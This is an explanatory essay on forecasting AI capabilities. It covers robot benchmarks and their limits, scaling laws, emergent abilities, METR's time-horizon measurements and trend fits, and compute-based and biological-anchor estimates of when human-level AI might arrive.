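Training a model's weights has so far given narrower gains. *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (2026) reports that a language model succeeded in 1 of 540 attempts on the same set of tasks before training and 21 afterwards. Fifteen of those 21 successes were on the two tasks used in training. The base models differ, so these figures don't show whether notes or weight training works better, but they do show that a robot skill may transfer poorly to other tasks.

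### Speed and reliability

PhAIL (Physical AI Leaderboard) measures how many items a robot moves in an hour and how often someone has to help, which matter more to a warehouse manager than whether the robot can pick up a tube of toothpaste. The test uses a real arm that moves items one by one from one container to another. PhAIL tested four VLAs over hundreds of runs each, with the same objects and conditions.

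In April 2026 the best model worked at 5% of human throughput and needed a person's help about every four minutes, according to PhAIL's *The VLA Reality Check*. If each rescue took half a minute, one attendant could look after about eight robots, which together would pick 40% as much as one person. The attendant would therefore pick more by working alone than by looking after the robots.

The models also differed in how much small disturbances reduced their performance. When something blocked the external camera, one model's performance fell by 22 percentage points and another's by only 6.

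Comparing a robot gripper with bare human hands sets a harsh standard. The leaderboard's later scoring method instead compares the model with a person steering the same arm by remote control (*teleoperation*). This is a fairer test of the software, because the arm can't explain why the model is slower than the person. The four models were open-source systems from the spring, so the 5% should not be read as the limit for newer ones.

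A robot's low speed does not always matter. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, says robots are typically 3 to 10 times slower than people but can work 20 hours a day. A robot that is five times slower would do four hours' worth of human work in that time, or half of an eight-hour shift. In a home, a slow robot can tidy up while everyone is out.

When language models control robots, thinking causes most of the delay. In Apple's real-world trials, a successful attempt took an average of 280 seconds, and the arm was moving for only 69 of them. Some of this delay is easy to fix. In a test Laurente-Ticong describes, changing only Astra's control software cut the median time for standing up three bottles from 16.6 minutes to 4. Bagherieh and colleagues call their approach impractical for now, but add that a robot model that fails every other task is also impractical, however fast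 it is.

### Why robot scores are hard to interpret

The 42 simulated tasks that Opus 5.5 practised come from *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that also includes 18 tasks on real robots. The simulated tasks fall into five categories: generalisation, memory, precision, long jobs and open-ended instructions. GPT-6 Astra briefly had the highest score on them, ahead of models built specially for robots.

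Understanding Robots, a robotics publication, looked at which tasks the points came from. Astra did very well on tasks that need general knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to form the largest possible number. It struggled with precise movements, where the best specialised models were stronger. If the test had included a couple more tasks that need precise movements, another model might have come first.

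The scoring rule adds to the problem. RoboDojo averages the tasks in each category and then averages the five categories. Generalisation has twelve tasks and memory only six, so each memory task counts twice as much. Mastering one more memory task adds 3.3 points to a model's overall score, compared with 1.7 for a generalisation task. Weighting all tasks equally would be just as valid, but could change which model ranks first. RoboDojo has since put language-model agents and specialised robot models in separate rankings.

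Scores from different benchmarks are even harder to compare. Without practice, Opus 5.5 completed 82.8% of the trials on RoboLab-120 and 26.4% on RoboDojo, so either score alone would be a poor guide to its ability. On RoboDojo it had to coordinate two arms without directly measuring distance, and the mahjong task shows that it did not always identify what counted as success.

Trials on real robots avoid the errors of simulation, but they are slow. Understanding Robots reports that the startup Pantograph needed a day and a half to run 160 trials with six robots. Small samples leave a lot of room for luck. Apple's tests used nine trials per task, and a robot with a true success rate of 72% has about a one in twenty chance of succeeding in all nine.

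Developers can also prepare a robot for a particular test. At the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing in August 2026, a robot beat the human record for 100 metres. The robots in that race ran into a barrier instead of stopping as a runner would, and one caught fire. Epoch AI advises against assuming that a skill transfers to other tasks or settings unless someone has shown that it does. Nobody can check this for many leading American models, because their makers publish videos and blog posts but hardly any outsiders have tested the models.

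### Are data and touch the missing ingredients?

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, argued in 2025 that robots lack the kind of data that made language models possible. He estimated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read the text used to train a large language model, and no similar collection of data on robot movements exists. He proposed using conventional engineering to make robots useful first, so that they collect data while they work.

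Companies that train on human video reply that people already produce the data all day. Леви reports that Index grows by about 35 minutes of video every second. That is 2,100 years of video a year, so it would take just under half a century to reach 100,000 years. The collection could grow faster, since the number of weekly contributors has risen from the 44,000 in Figure's *Introducing Index* to more than 86,000. But an hour of video is not equivalent to an hour of reading, and a video of someone folding a towel does not contain the motor commands a robot would need. The jump from 9% to 56% is good evidence that the video helps anyway. In Figure's *Project Go-Big*, robots learned to navigate cluttered homes from human video alone, although navigation is easier to copy than handling objects.

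Simulation can also supply almost unlimited practice, and it worked for balance in Helix 02. It is harder to use for handling objects, because engineers have to simulate friction, mass and contact accurately for everything the robot touches. Apple's results challenge Goldberg more directly, since the language model used no robot demonstrations. If that approach becomes fast enough, the data gap may matter much less for jobs that a robot can work out step by step, though it would still matter for quick or delicate movements.

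Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, thinks developers of humanoid robots are collecting the wrong kind of data. Human hands rely on touch to notice that something is slipping, bending or about to break, and collecting more video would not capture what they feel.

One response to Brooks's argument is to give robots a sense of touch. Figure's newer hands have touch sensors and cameras in the palms, and the company says the hands can pick out single pills and push exact volumes from a syringe. Figure has not published failure rates for these demonstrations, and sensors on a robot do not add touch to the human videos it learned from. The broken dishes in the simulated tests are consistent with Brooks's argument, although clumsy control could also explain them. A robot's hands can also limit which tasks it can do. Physical Intelligence, which developed π0.5,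 found that its robot's gripper could not do one orange-peeling task without a tool.

Helix 2.5's results are evidence against the strongest version of Brooks's claim. It folded unfamiliar towels 62% of the time, and most of its advantage over the untrained copy came from video. His argument is more convincing when the important contact is out of sight, such as when a gasket settles into its groove or a bolt begins to cross-thread. None of these tests shows a robot handling such contact reliably.

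### Robots at work

Factories have used robots for decades without any of these abilities. A machine that repeats one programmed weld on identical car bodies does not need to understand an instruction or recognise an object such as a towel. Five million industrial robots were in operation in 2025, and more than 600,000 were installed that year, according to figures from the International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, reported by Market Business News. These totals include all kinds of industrial robots, so they do not show how many use recent AI models.

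There are far fewer humanoid robots. In a ten-month pilot at BMW's plant in South Carolina, the humanoid Figure 02 moved more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts into position for welding. It ran for about 1,250 hours, less than a full-time employee works in a year, and moved about one part every 50 seconds. BMW had to add safety barriers and improve the factory's mobile network.

Home robots are at an earlier commercial stage. The company 1X is taking orders for its $20,000 NEO robot and plans to make the first American deliveries in 2026. NEO will have only basic autonomy at first, and owners can book a remote human expert to supervise chores that it hasn't learned or that are too complicated for it. Sales of such robots will therefore be weak evidence of what AI can do unless their makers also report how many hours people spend helping them.

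## Can trend lines predict an ability that current models lack?

The language models that controlled a simulated humanoid for Artificial Analysis did very badly at loading a dishwasher or a washing machine. Extending a line through the scores of successive models is little help in forecasting when a robot will manage these chores, because there is almost nothing to plot for the dishes yet and every score for the laundry is zero. Trend lines have predicted some other things about AI very well, so it is important to know which ones.

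### What a scaling law predicts

A *scaling law* is a fitted formula that relates a model's prediction error to its size, data or training compute. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind published one of the best known in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022):

$$L = 1.69 + \frac{406}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{411}{D^{0.28}}$$

Here *L* is the *loss*, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token of a text. *N* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of tokens in the training data. The 1.69 is error that no model can remove, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next. For a model with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens of data, the formula gives a loss of 1.94. Using ten times as many weights and ten times as much data would take about 100 times the compute and lower the loss to 1.81. Researchers at Epoch AI later refitted the same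 formula to the data and got different constants.

Developers can use such formulas to plan. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company predicted GPT-4's final loss from much smaller models, some trained with 10,000 times less compute.

Nobody can tell from a loss of 1.81 whether a model can diagnose a broken pump. The loss is an average over all kinds of text, and an important ability may affect very little of it. Suppose that one token in 10,000 requires arithmetic, and that learning arithmetic cuts the loss on each of those tokens by 5. The average falls by only 0.0005, too little to notice in a drop from 1.94 to 1.81. The average loss can therefore fall smoothly even when a particular ability appears all at once.

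### Emergence and the scoring rule

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability *emergent* if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it, and they collected many apparent examples. The smaller versions of GPT-3, for instance, scored close to zero on a set of arithmetic problems, but the score jumped in the version with 13 billion weights. Wei and colleagues concluded that nobody could have predicted such abilities just by extrapolating from the smaller models' results.

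Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. Suppose a 20-token answer earns a point only if every token is right. A model that gets each token right 80% of the time, with independent mistakes, gets the whole answer right about 1% of the time (0.8^20).

| Accuracy per token | Wrong tokens in an average answer | Whole answer right |
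|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 0.0001% |
| 80% | 4 | 1.2% |
| 90% | 2 | 12% |
| 95% | 1 | 36% |
| 99% | 0.2 | 82% |

A plot of only the last column shows no progress for a long time and then a sudden rise, even though the model was improving throughout. Schaeffer and colleagues found that over 92% of the emergent abilities in one large collection of tests appeared under two scoring rules, both of which give no credit for a near miss. When they scored GPT-3's arithmetic by counting wrong tokens instead, the sudden jump mostly became a steady improvement.

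This is a good explanation of many jumps, but "mirage" is too strong a word for what users experience, because a bank transfer with 19 of 20 account digits right still goes to the wrong account. The reply is useful because it suggests a forecasting method, which is to find a score that gives partial credit, extrapolate it, and convert the result back into accuracy on whole answers. Small errors in the score can grow large in that conversion. A forecaster who predicts 90% accuracy per token when the true figure is 95% will underestimate accuracy on 20-token answers by a factor of three.

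Giving partial credit doesn't always reveal gradual improvement, either. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues found tasks on which models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below a threshold, even under smoother scoring rules. That same year, Schaeffer and other colleagues found that multiple-choice scores are also hard to predict because they depend on how much probability a model gives to each wrong answer as well as the right one. A forecaster therefore has to predict all of these probabilities.

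### How METR measures a time horizon

A scaling law works best for models built in the same way. Much recent progress has come from practice after the main training and from better harnesses, and leading developers rarely publish how much compute they used. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, avoids both problems by plotting ability against release date. It measures ability as a *time horizon*, which is how long skilled humans take to do the tasks that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reported that the time human experts needed for a task strongly predicted whether models could do it.

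Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe the procedure. METR assembled 228 tasks, mostly in software, each with a program that marks the result as a success or failure. It typically timed about four attempts by engineers at each task and averaged the successful ones. For 29% of the tasks it had no valid timing and used an expert's estimate. Each AI then tried the tasks, usually several times, and METR fitted a curve to its results:

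$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta\,(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)$$

In this formula, *p* is the AI's chance of completing a task that takes a person *t* minutes, *h* is its time horizon, and *β* controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the right-hand side is zero and the chance is 50%. Suppose an AI has a horizon of one hour, and its odds of success halve each time the task doubles in length. It will complete 80% of 15-minute tasks, 67% of half-hour tasks, 33% of two-hour tasks and 11% of eight-hour tasks. An AI can therefore complete some tasks that are longer than its horizon. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) points out that the horizon isn't the time an AI can work unattended.

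An AI with a 50% success rate might have an even chance on every task, in which case two runs of the same task would both succeed 25% of the time. Or it might always complete half of the tasks and never complete the others, in which case both runs would succeed 50% of the time. METR's data lean towards the second pattern. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that if success depended only on task length and the runs were independent, an AI's runs on the same task would all have the same result in about 60% of cases, but the observed figure was 83%.

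METR's curve can't show that an AI's risk of failing, per minute of human work, declines as a task goes on, although several analysts had read it that way. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that a constant or even a rising risk can produce exactly the same curve if some tasks are harder than others. The repeated runs do contain some information about how the risk changes. For five leading models on an earlier version of METR's tasks, Zhao found that these runs are evidence against a constant or falling risk, though only under assumptions that can't be checked with the data. On the later version, the answer depends on how METR got the human times.

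The repeated runs show why averages can mislead forecasters. An AI that completes half of the eight-hour tasks may have almost no chance of completing many of the others, and the rising trend line doesn't show which of those it will be able to complete next.

Equal steps on METR's plot may not be equal gains in ability either. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each task is for AI from which systems completed it, then compared that difficulty with how long the task takes humans. Difficulty barely rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, so an AI needs much less improvement to extend its horizon from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Their method mainly changes the estimates for models from GPT-4's era and nearly agrees with METR's for the strongest models. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

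### Two years ahead

METR originally found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gave a doubling time of only 89 days for models since 2024. The most recent figure is 3.6 months, according to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, who also cites a report that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Starting from a horizon of 40 hours, and counting 2,000 hours as a working year, the different rates give these results after two years:

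| Doubling time | Doublings in two years | Growth | New horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 207 days | 3.5 | 12-fold | 11 or 12 working weeks |
| 3.6 months | 6.7 | 100-fold | 2 working years |
| 89 days | 8.2 | nearly 300-fold | 6 working years |

The top and bottom rows differ by a factor of about 25, mostly because their trend lines start at different dates. Starting earlier adds data, but much of it comes from models such as GPT-2 that developers trained very differently from current ones. The more recent data is more relevant, but with fewer points, two or three unusual models can more easily change the line's slope.

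*The Customer Is the Builder* extends METR's trend lines to tasks that take a working year and gives ranges for the dates, but calls the dates an extrapolation, not a forecast of when products will be replaced. The ranges account only for which models happen to be in the sample and leave out any error in the tasks themselves, so the real uncertainty is larger.

### Measuring the longest tasks

Errors in the tasks are worst at the top of the scale, where forecasters most need accuracy. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives an interval of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, going from the low end to the high end would take more than a year.

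A small example shows why the interval is so wide. Suppose a test has only five tasks of about 20 hours, and the odds of success halve with each doubling of length, as before. An AI that completes two of the five has odds of 2 to 3, which puts its horizon at about 13 hours. If it completes one more by luck, the odds become 3 to 2 and the horizon more than doubles, to 30 hours. If it completes all five, the test gives only a lower bound on its horizon.

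More long tasks would help, but they are expensive. To time four engineers on each of 50 week-long tasks, METR would have to pay for 8,000 hours of work, or four working years, and failed attempts would not count. The shortage of long tasks is one reason to exclude models with horizons above 16 hours from a fitted trend, as *The Customer Is the Builder* does, following METR's rule.

METR revised its tasks in November 2026. The full title of its update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes the warning that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The new tasks are longer, and METR had to estimate how long many of them would take people. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, says METR also added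 open-ended tasks. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers found none of the designs useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Faisal's figure of a working week therefore applies only to tasks with a checkable result. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in principle why tasks longer than the present ones should follow the same trend line. Difficulty could rise steeply beyond a week, if longer projects depend more on choosing what to do, or it could flatten as it does between 2 and 30 minutes.

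### How far do benchmark trends carry over to real work?

Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the benchmark shows almost nothing about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of office workers. He bases much of his argument on METR's own list of ways the benchmark differs from real work. A program marks every answer, the AI doesn't have to work with or compete against other agents, resources are rarely scarce, and mistakes rarely have serious consequences. He also objects that METR timed a small and unrepresentative group of people.

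Companies' own records can help test whether METR's trend applies to real tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often agents completed research tasks inside the company without help. Between March and October 2026, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. If the odds of success halve each time task length doubles, the horizon doubled every four to five months, close to METR's rate. This estimate is rough, partly because researchers may give agents different work as the agents improve, but it is hard to reconcile with the view that METR's trend has almost nothing to do with real tasks.

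But the horizon itself is far short of a working week, since an agent that completes 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks has a horizon of around two or three hours. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, an essay on Ramez Naam's website, finds an even larger gap at a success rate of 80%. It puts the horizon at about 16 minutes for OpenAI's internal work and nine minutes for Google's. Extrapolations from benchmarks give horizons 33 and 41 times as long. The essay also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than those extrapolations predict.

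Part of the gap comes from how human time is defined. METR times skilled programmers who are new to the problem, and a specialist may be up to ten times faster, according to the essay. That alone could reduce a 33-fold gap to about threefold. Bad instructions also make high success rates much harder to reach. If 15% of requests are too vague for anyone to carry out, an agent has to complete 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. Most of the gap remains after the essay adjusts OpenAI's figure to account for such problems.

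The type of task matters as much as its length. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models. A manager trying to predict whether AI will take over a particular job would do better to start with records of that job than with METR's trend line.

### Exponential growth or an S-curve?

Exponential growth always ends eventually, and the early part of an S-curve looks almost the same as an exponential. Suppose an ability's score starts at 1 and at first doubles every period. After three periods, a pure exponential reaches 8.0, an S-curve that will level off at 1,000 reaches 7.9, and one that will level off at 100 reaches 7.5. Measurement error could easily hide the difference. After ten periods, the three reach 1,024, 506 and 91.

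In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that METR's data supported an S-curve at least as well as an exponential. They fitted an S-curve to the horizons of 15 leading models and found that its *inflection point*, where growth stops speeding up, fell on 6 June 2025. Their curve's average squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

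This comparison favours the S-curve because Ge and colleagues measured errors in plain time, which makes the result depend almost entirely on the newest models. METR fits its line to the logarithm of the horizon, so a 50% error counts about the same for every model. In plain time, a 50% error is 80 minutes for a model with a 160-minute horizon and two minutes for one with a four-minute horizon. Squaring the errors makes the larger one count 1,600 times as much. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not fair. They also note that their statistical models have more adjustable numbers than METR's, and that they checked the fit only on the data they had used to make it. They consider continued exponential growth plausible, and say their aim was to show how fragile such forecasts are.

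Later models improved faster than either the S-curve or the old exponential trend predicted. An S-curve of this kind reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. GPT-5 was released two months after that point, and METR first estimated its time horizon at about 2.3 hours, so a curve passing near that estimate would level off below five hours. METR has since changed its tasks and raised the estimate to about 3.6 hours, which would put the ceiling at around seven. Astra's time horizon of a working week is far above both ceilings. It is also well above the exponential trend, which doubles every seven months and would have taken GPT-5's 3.6 hours only to about 13 by Astra's release in September 2026.

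Ge and colleagues also proposed a model in which a system's ability is the product of two S-curves, one for the basic language model and one for *reasoning*, the training in step-by-step problem solving that developers introduced in 2024. They prove that a product of staggered S-curves can keep growing fast for a long time and then level off once the last curve passes its inflection point. Their fit put the inflection point for reasoning at June 2026, and its forecast diverged from METR's exponential in early July.

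The levelling-off had not appeared by November. The model could still be right if a third S-curve has begun, perhaps from agents that practise on longer tasks. But the model is hard to refute if any continued growth can be attributed to another breakthrough. A forecast then depends on whether the next breakthrough will come in time, which, as Ge and colleagues conclude, can't be determined from data on past horizons.

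### A score of zero has no slope

A trend line needs past scores, and an ability that current models lack may not have any. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* gives an example. In 2013, someone with a chart of speech-recognition scores might have estimated the scores for 2015, but would have had no reason from the chart to expect reading comprehension to improve rapidly after 2016.

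A more recent case is ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation made up of small games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then win in few moves. People can solve all the games. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives 0.50% as the best score of a leading model around the test's release in March 2026. Its later posts report 30.16% for Claude Opus 5 on 24 July and 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. These scores are comparable because they come from a standard harness. Astra scored 99.9% on the same day with a different harness, which used OpenAI's own features for managing a long context.

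Nobody could have got 62.7% by extending the scores available in March. By late July there were two useful points, and a forecaster could have drawn a line through them to 3 September. The result depends heavily on what the line assumes:

| Assumption | Forecast for 3 September |
|---|---|
| The score gains the same number of points each day | 40% |
| The odds of success grow by the same factor each day | about 66% |
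| The score grows by the same factor each day | 121%, which is impossible |

The forecast from the odds is very close to 62.7%, but it is easy to choose the right scale after seeing the answer. With only two points, from different models, the match could well be luck. Still, this forecast could have been made in July, which would have been impossible if the March score had been exactly zero, because no growth factor turns zero into 30%.

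The scoring rule probably hid some progress. A system that wins a game after hundreds of wasted moves gets little credit, even though it has worked out what the game is about. A record of how many games each model eventually finished, or how many rules it identified, might have given an earlier warning by showing improvement while the official score was still near zero.

Testers can also look for rare successes by running more attempts. Zero successes in 90 attempts, as with the laundry, are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 3%. In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023), Hu, Liu and colleagues let small models attempt a problem up to many thousands of times, until one attempt succeeded. This turned apparent zeros into small positive rates that they could extrapolate. The method is practical for short programs that a computer can check,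 but a robot would take too long to load a washing machine 10,000 times.

Another approach is to train a current model on the missing task and see how well it learns. Snell, Wallace and colleagues tried this in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024). The extra training made an ability appear in weaker models than it otherwise would, and in some cases this let them predict whether it would appear in models trained with up to four times as much compute. Four times is not far ahead when developers increase compute quickly, and the method requires examples of the task. But a model that learns the task from a few hundred examples is closer to being able to do it than one that learns nothing from them.

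A forecaster could also have used the history of an earlier ARC test, where scores stayed near zero for years before rising quickly. That history gives reason to think that scores on ARC-AGI-3 might also rise quickly once they start to rise, but it gives little idea of when that will happen.

### When to extend the line

A trend is most reliable for predicting performance on tasks like those it was measured on. METR's trend line is reasonable evidence about somewhat longer software tasks with checkable answers, but poor evidence about physical chores such as laundry. Astra can finish a week of programming, yet a newer version of it could not do a chore that takes a person a few minutes. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR found only a weak link between how long a video-understanding task takes a person and whether AI succeeds at it, and they suggest that human time may be the wrong measure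 for robots.

The forecaster also needs a score that can improve before the robot can complete the whole task. For the washing machine, this could be how often the robot reaches the basket, picks up a shirt, gets it to the door and lets go of it inside. If the first two rates are rising but the last stays at zero, the trend is a reason to expect better walking and gripping, but not a finished load. A score can show progress only until it reaches its maximum, which leading benchmarks often do within two years of release, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026).

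Finally, whatever has been driving the trend has to continue. A line plotted against release dates summarises growth in compute, data, spending and research ideas, so its slope will change if that growth speeds up or slows down. Suppose that each doubling of the horizon takes four times as much compute. If developers quadruple compute every year, the horizon doubles every year, but if they can only double compute every year, the horizon takes two years to double. Growth in the inputs can also speed up, and a line through earlier scores will then be too low. METR estimated that scores for Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, and attributed most of the change to AI's help with research, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

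A forecaster can test a trend line by fitting it to older models' scores and checking how well it predicts the newest models' scores. If the line has predicted scores six months ahead with small errors, the forecaster can trust it somewhat for the next six months, but much less for the next six years. The test requires at least a few scores above zero. If nobody has measured how well robots can feel that a bolt is about to strip its thread, the forecaster has no scores at all and needs other evidence, such as how people acquire the skill and whether anyone can collect the data to teach it to robots.

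## What can be predicted when there is no trend to extend?

For tasks that AI can't do at all, Erdil thinks forecasters should work out how hard the task is in itself. They can ask what the human brain needs in order to do it, how much data there is to learn from, and what resources it takes to check an attempt. His method relies on the fact that people can already do such tasks, which shows that they are possible. For example, nobody has scored robots on feeling when a bolt is about to strip its thread, but mechanics can feel it. Erdil accepts that extending past results often works better for tasks that AI already does with some minimal competence.

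### What a brain needs

Erdil lists four things that should together be enough to build a neural network for any mental task that people can do:

1. About 10^15 FLOP a second to run it.
2. About 10^24 FLOP to train it, which is what a brain performs by the age of thirty.
3. A learning algorithm that takes up much less than 100 megabytes, and that an evolutionary search could find with much less than 10^45 FLOP.
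4. As much data as a person takes in over a lifetime.

The figure used so far for the brain's computing speed comes from counting synapses, the junctions between nerve cells. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, estimates that a brain has about 100 trillion of them and that each fires between 1 and 100 times a second. If each firing is worth roughly one arithmetic operation, the brain performs 10^14 to 10^16 operations a second. *Thermodynamic Bound on Energy and Negentropy Costs of Inference* (2025) notes that published estimates vary by multiple orders of magnitude, and calculates a physical ceiling of about 3 × 10^21 bits a second for a brain running on about 10 watts. Bits and FLOP are different units, but the ceiling is high enough that Erdil's figure could be much too low. If the brain performed 10^18 FLOP a second, the training figure would rise to 10^27 FLOP.

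The third condition rests on the size of the human genome. Storing the strength of every synapse in the brain, at one byte per synapse, would take about 100 terabytes, while the genome holds a few hundred megabytes. Genes therefore have room only for the brain's general layout, its way of learning and some instincts. On this view, evolution was a search for a good learning method, and that method trains the brain during childhood.

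Erdil thinks developers can already meet the first, second and fourth conditions for most tasks, and lack only the learning algorithm. Some robot tasks are exceptions. Nobody has recorded what a person feels by touch over a lifetime, so the bolt example lacks the data as well as the algorithm.

### Turning a search into a probability

Nobody knows how much computing it will take to find a learning method as good as the brain's. Erdil assumes it will take more than people have used so far, a total he puts between 10^26 and 10^30 FLOP, but no more than 10^45. He uses a *log-uniform prior*, which gives every order of magnitude in that range the same probability, so the answer is as likely to lie between 10^30 and 10^31 as between 10^44 and 10^45.

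He expects the running total to grow about a thousandfold by the end of the decade, which is three orders of magnitude. Starting from 10^30, the chance of finding the right method in that time is

$$\frac{33-30}{45-30} = \frac{3}{15} = 20\%$$

Starting from 10^26, the probability is 3/19, or about 16%. Erdil halves the 20% in case the whole model is wrong, which leaves a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030. He argues that the chance should be significantly higher, because developers can make up for a worse learning method with more training compute and spread the cost over all the copies they run.

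The thousandfold growth is plausible. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* lists an Epoch AI finding that the world's AI computing capacity doubles every seven months. At that rate, capacity would double ten times, or grow 1,024-fold, between March 2025, when Erdil wrote, and the end of 2030. Each doubling covers about 2% of his range. By late November 2026, about three of the ten doublings had passed without producing human-level AI, so the same assumptions now give about a 15% chance that it arrives during the other seven, before any halving.

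The upper limit is much less certain. Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, explain that Erdil got 10^45 by taking the energy that the Earth has received from the Sun and converting it into computing at the Landauer limit, the least energy that physics allows per operation. No animal comes close to that efficiency, and Ahuja and Schmidt get much lower limits by using the efficiency of a human brain or body instead. Other methods give higher limits.

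| Upper limit (FLOP) | Where it comes from | Chance from 10^30 | Chance from 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^40 | Sunlight, at the human body's efficiency | 29% | 21% |
| 10^41 | All the computing ever done by animals' nerve cells | 27% | 20% |
| 10^45 | Sunlight, at the Landauer limit | 20% | 16% |
| 10^47 | The nerve-cell figure, if evolution on Earth was very lucky | 18% | 14% |
| 10^60 | Simulating the whole Earth, molecule by molecule | 10% | 9% |

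The estimate allows for luck because it could only be made on a planet where intelligence evolved. If most similar planets never produce intelligence, rerunning evolution would probably take many more attempts.

Moving the limit by almost 20 orders of magnitude changes the answer only by a factor of three. The assumption that probability is spread evenly across orders of magnitude matters far more. If it were spread evenly across individual FLOPs instead, nearly all of it would lie close to 10^45, and the chance by 2030 would be about one in a trillion. That is hard to believe, since researchers would have to search about as long as evolution could have. But milder changes also have large effects. The chance is 36% if the probability falls steadily from 10^30 to nothing at 10^45, because people search more cleverly than natural selection, and 4% if it rises steadily from nothing over the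 same range.

No evidence favors one of these shapes over the others. It is also unclear which computing counts as part of the search, though it surely includes a failed experiment with a new training method and excludes a chatbot's reply to a customer. The calculation is a good argument against certainty that human-level AI is decades away, but a poor reason to prefer 20% to 5% or 35%.

### Cotra's biological anchors

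In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then an analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, used the brain in a different way. Erdil estimates how much computing it will take to *find* a better learning method. Cotra estimated how much it would take to *train* a "transformative" model with the methods of 2020, and then when a developer could afford it. By transformative she meant that many copies of the model would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She used six comparisons with biology, which she called anchors. Epoch AI's summary gives these central estimates and weights:

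| Anchor | Training compute (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| One human lifetime | 10^28 | 5% |
| Brain-sized network, short horizon | 10^32 | 15% |
| Network with as many weights as the genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Brain-sized network, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Brain-sized network, long horizon | 10^37 | 20% |
| All of evolution | 10^41 | 10% |

Cotra kept the last 10% for the possibility that all six were much too low. The lifetime figure is 10,000 times Erdil's, partly because the things engineers build tend to be less efficient than their counterparts in nature. "Horizon" here, unlike in METR's measure, means roughly how much experience a model needs before anyone can tell whether a change has made it better or worse. This ranges from seconds for predicting a word to years for running a business. Cotra considered the horizon her largest source of uncertainty.

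The evolution anchor multiplies three numbers. Nerve cells have existed for about 10^16 seconds, about 10^21 animals were alive at any time, and the average animal performed about 10^4 FLOP a second, as a nematode (a tiny worm) does.

Cotra's model gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*. When Cotra shared the draft in *Draft report on AI timelines*, she warned that the numbers were "very much in flux".

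Scott Alexander now thinks Cotra's middle date was about twenty years too late. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, he traces most of the error to one input. Cotra was nearly right about how much companies would spend and how fast chips would get cheaper, but she expected better algorithms to make each FLOP about 30% more productive every year, and the actual gain was about 200%. Together with faster growth in computing, this made *effective compute*, the amount of computing multiplied by its efficiency, grow 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold. Starting from the roughly 10^23 FLOP used to train GPT-3, reaching the medium-horizon anchor takes about 21 years at a constant 3.6-fold a year and about 11 years at 10.7-fold.

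She had based the 30% mainly on one study of image-recognition programs, and said she had spent less time on this input than on any other. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks, where there is more left to gain, than on the easy task in that study.

Alexander takes some comfort from this, since correcting one or two inputs would have produced a very good forecast. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* objects that the anchors were never connected to reality. More than 90% of the evolution anchor comes from nematodes, whose nervous systems have no obvious bearing on how people became intelligent, and averaging several estimates helps only if each has some relation to the truth. Alexander replies that the extreme anchors cancel out, so removing them barely changes the result. He may be right about the arithmetic, but then the forecast depends largely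 on the middle anchors, which could still be wrong.

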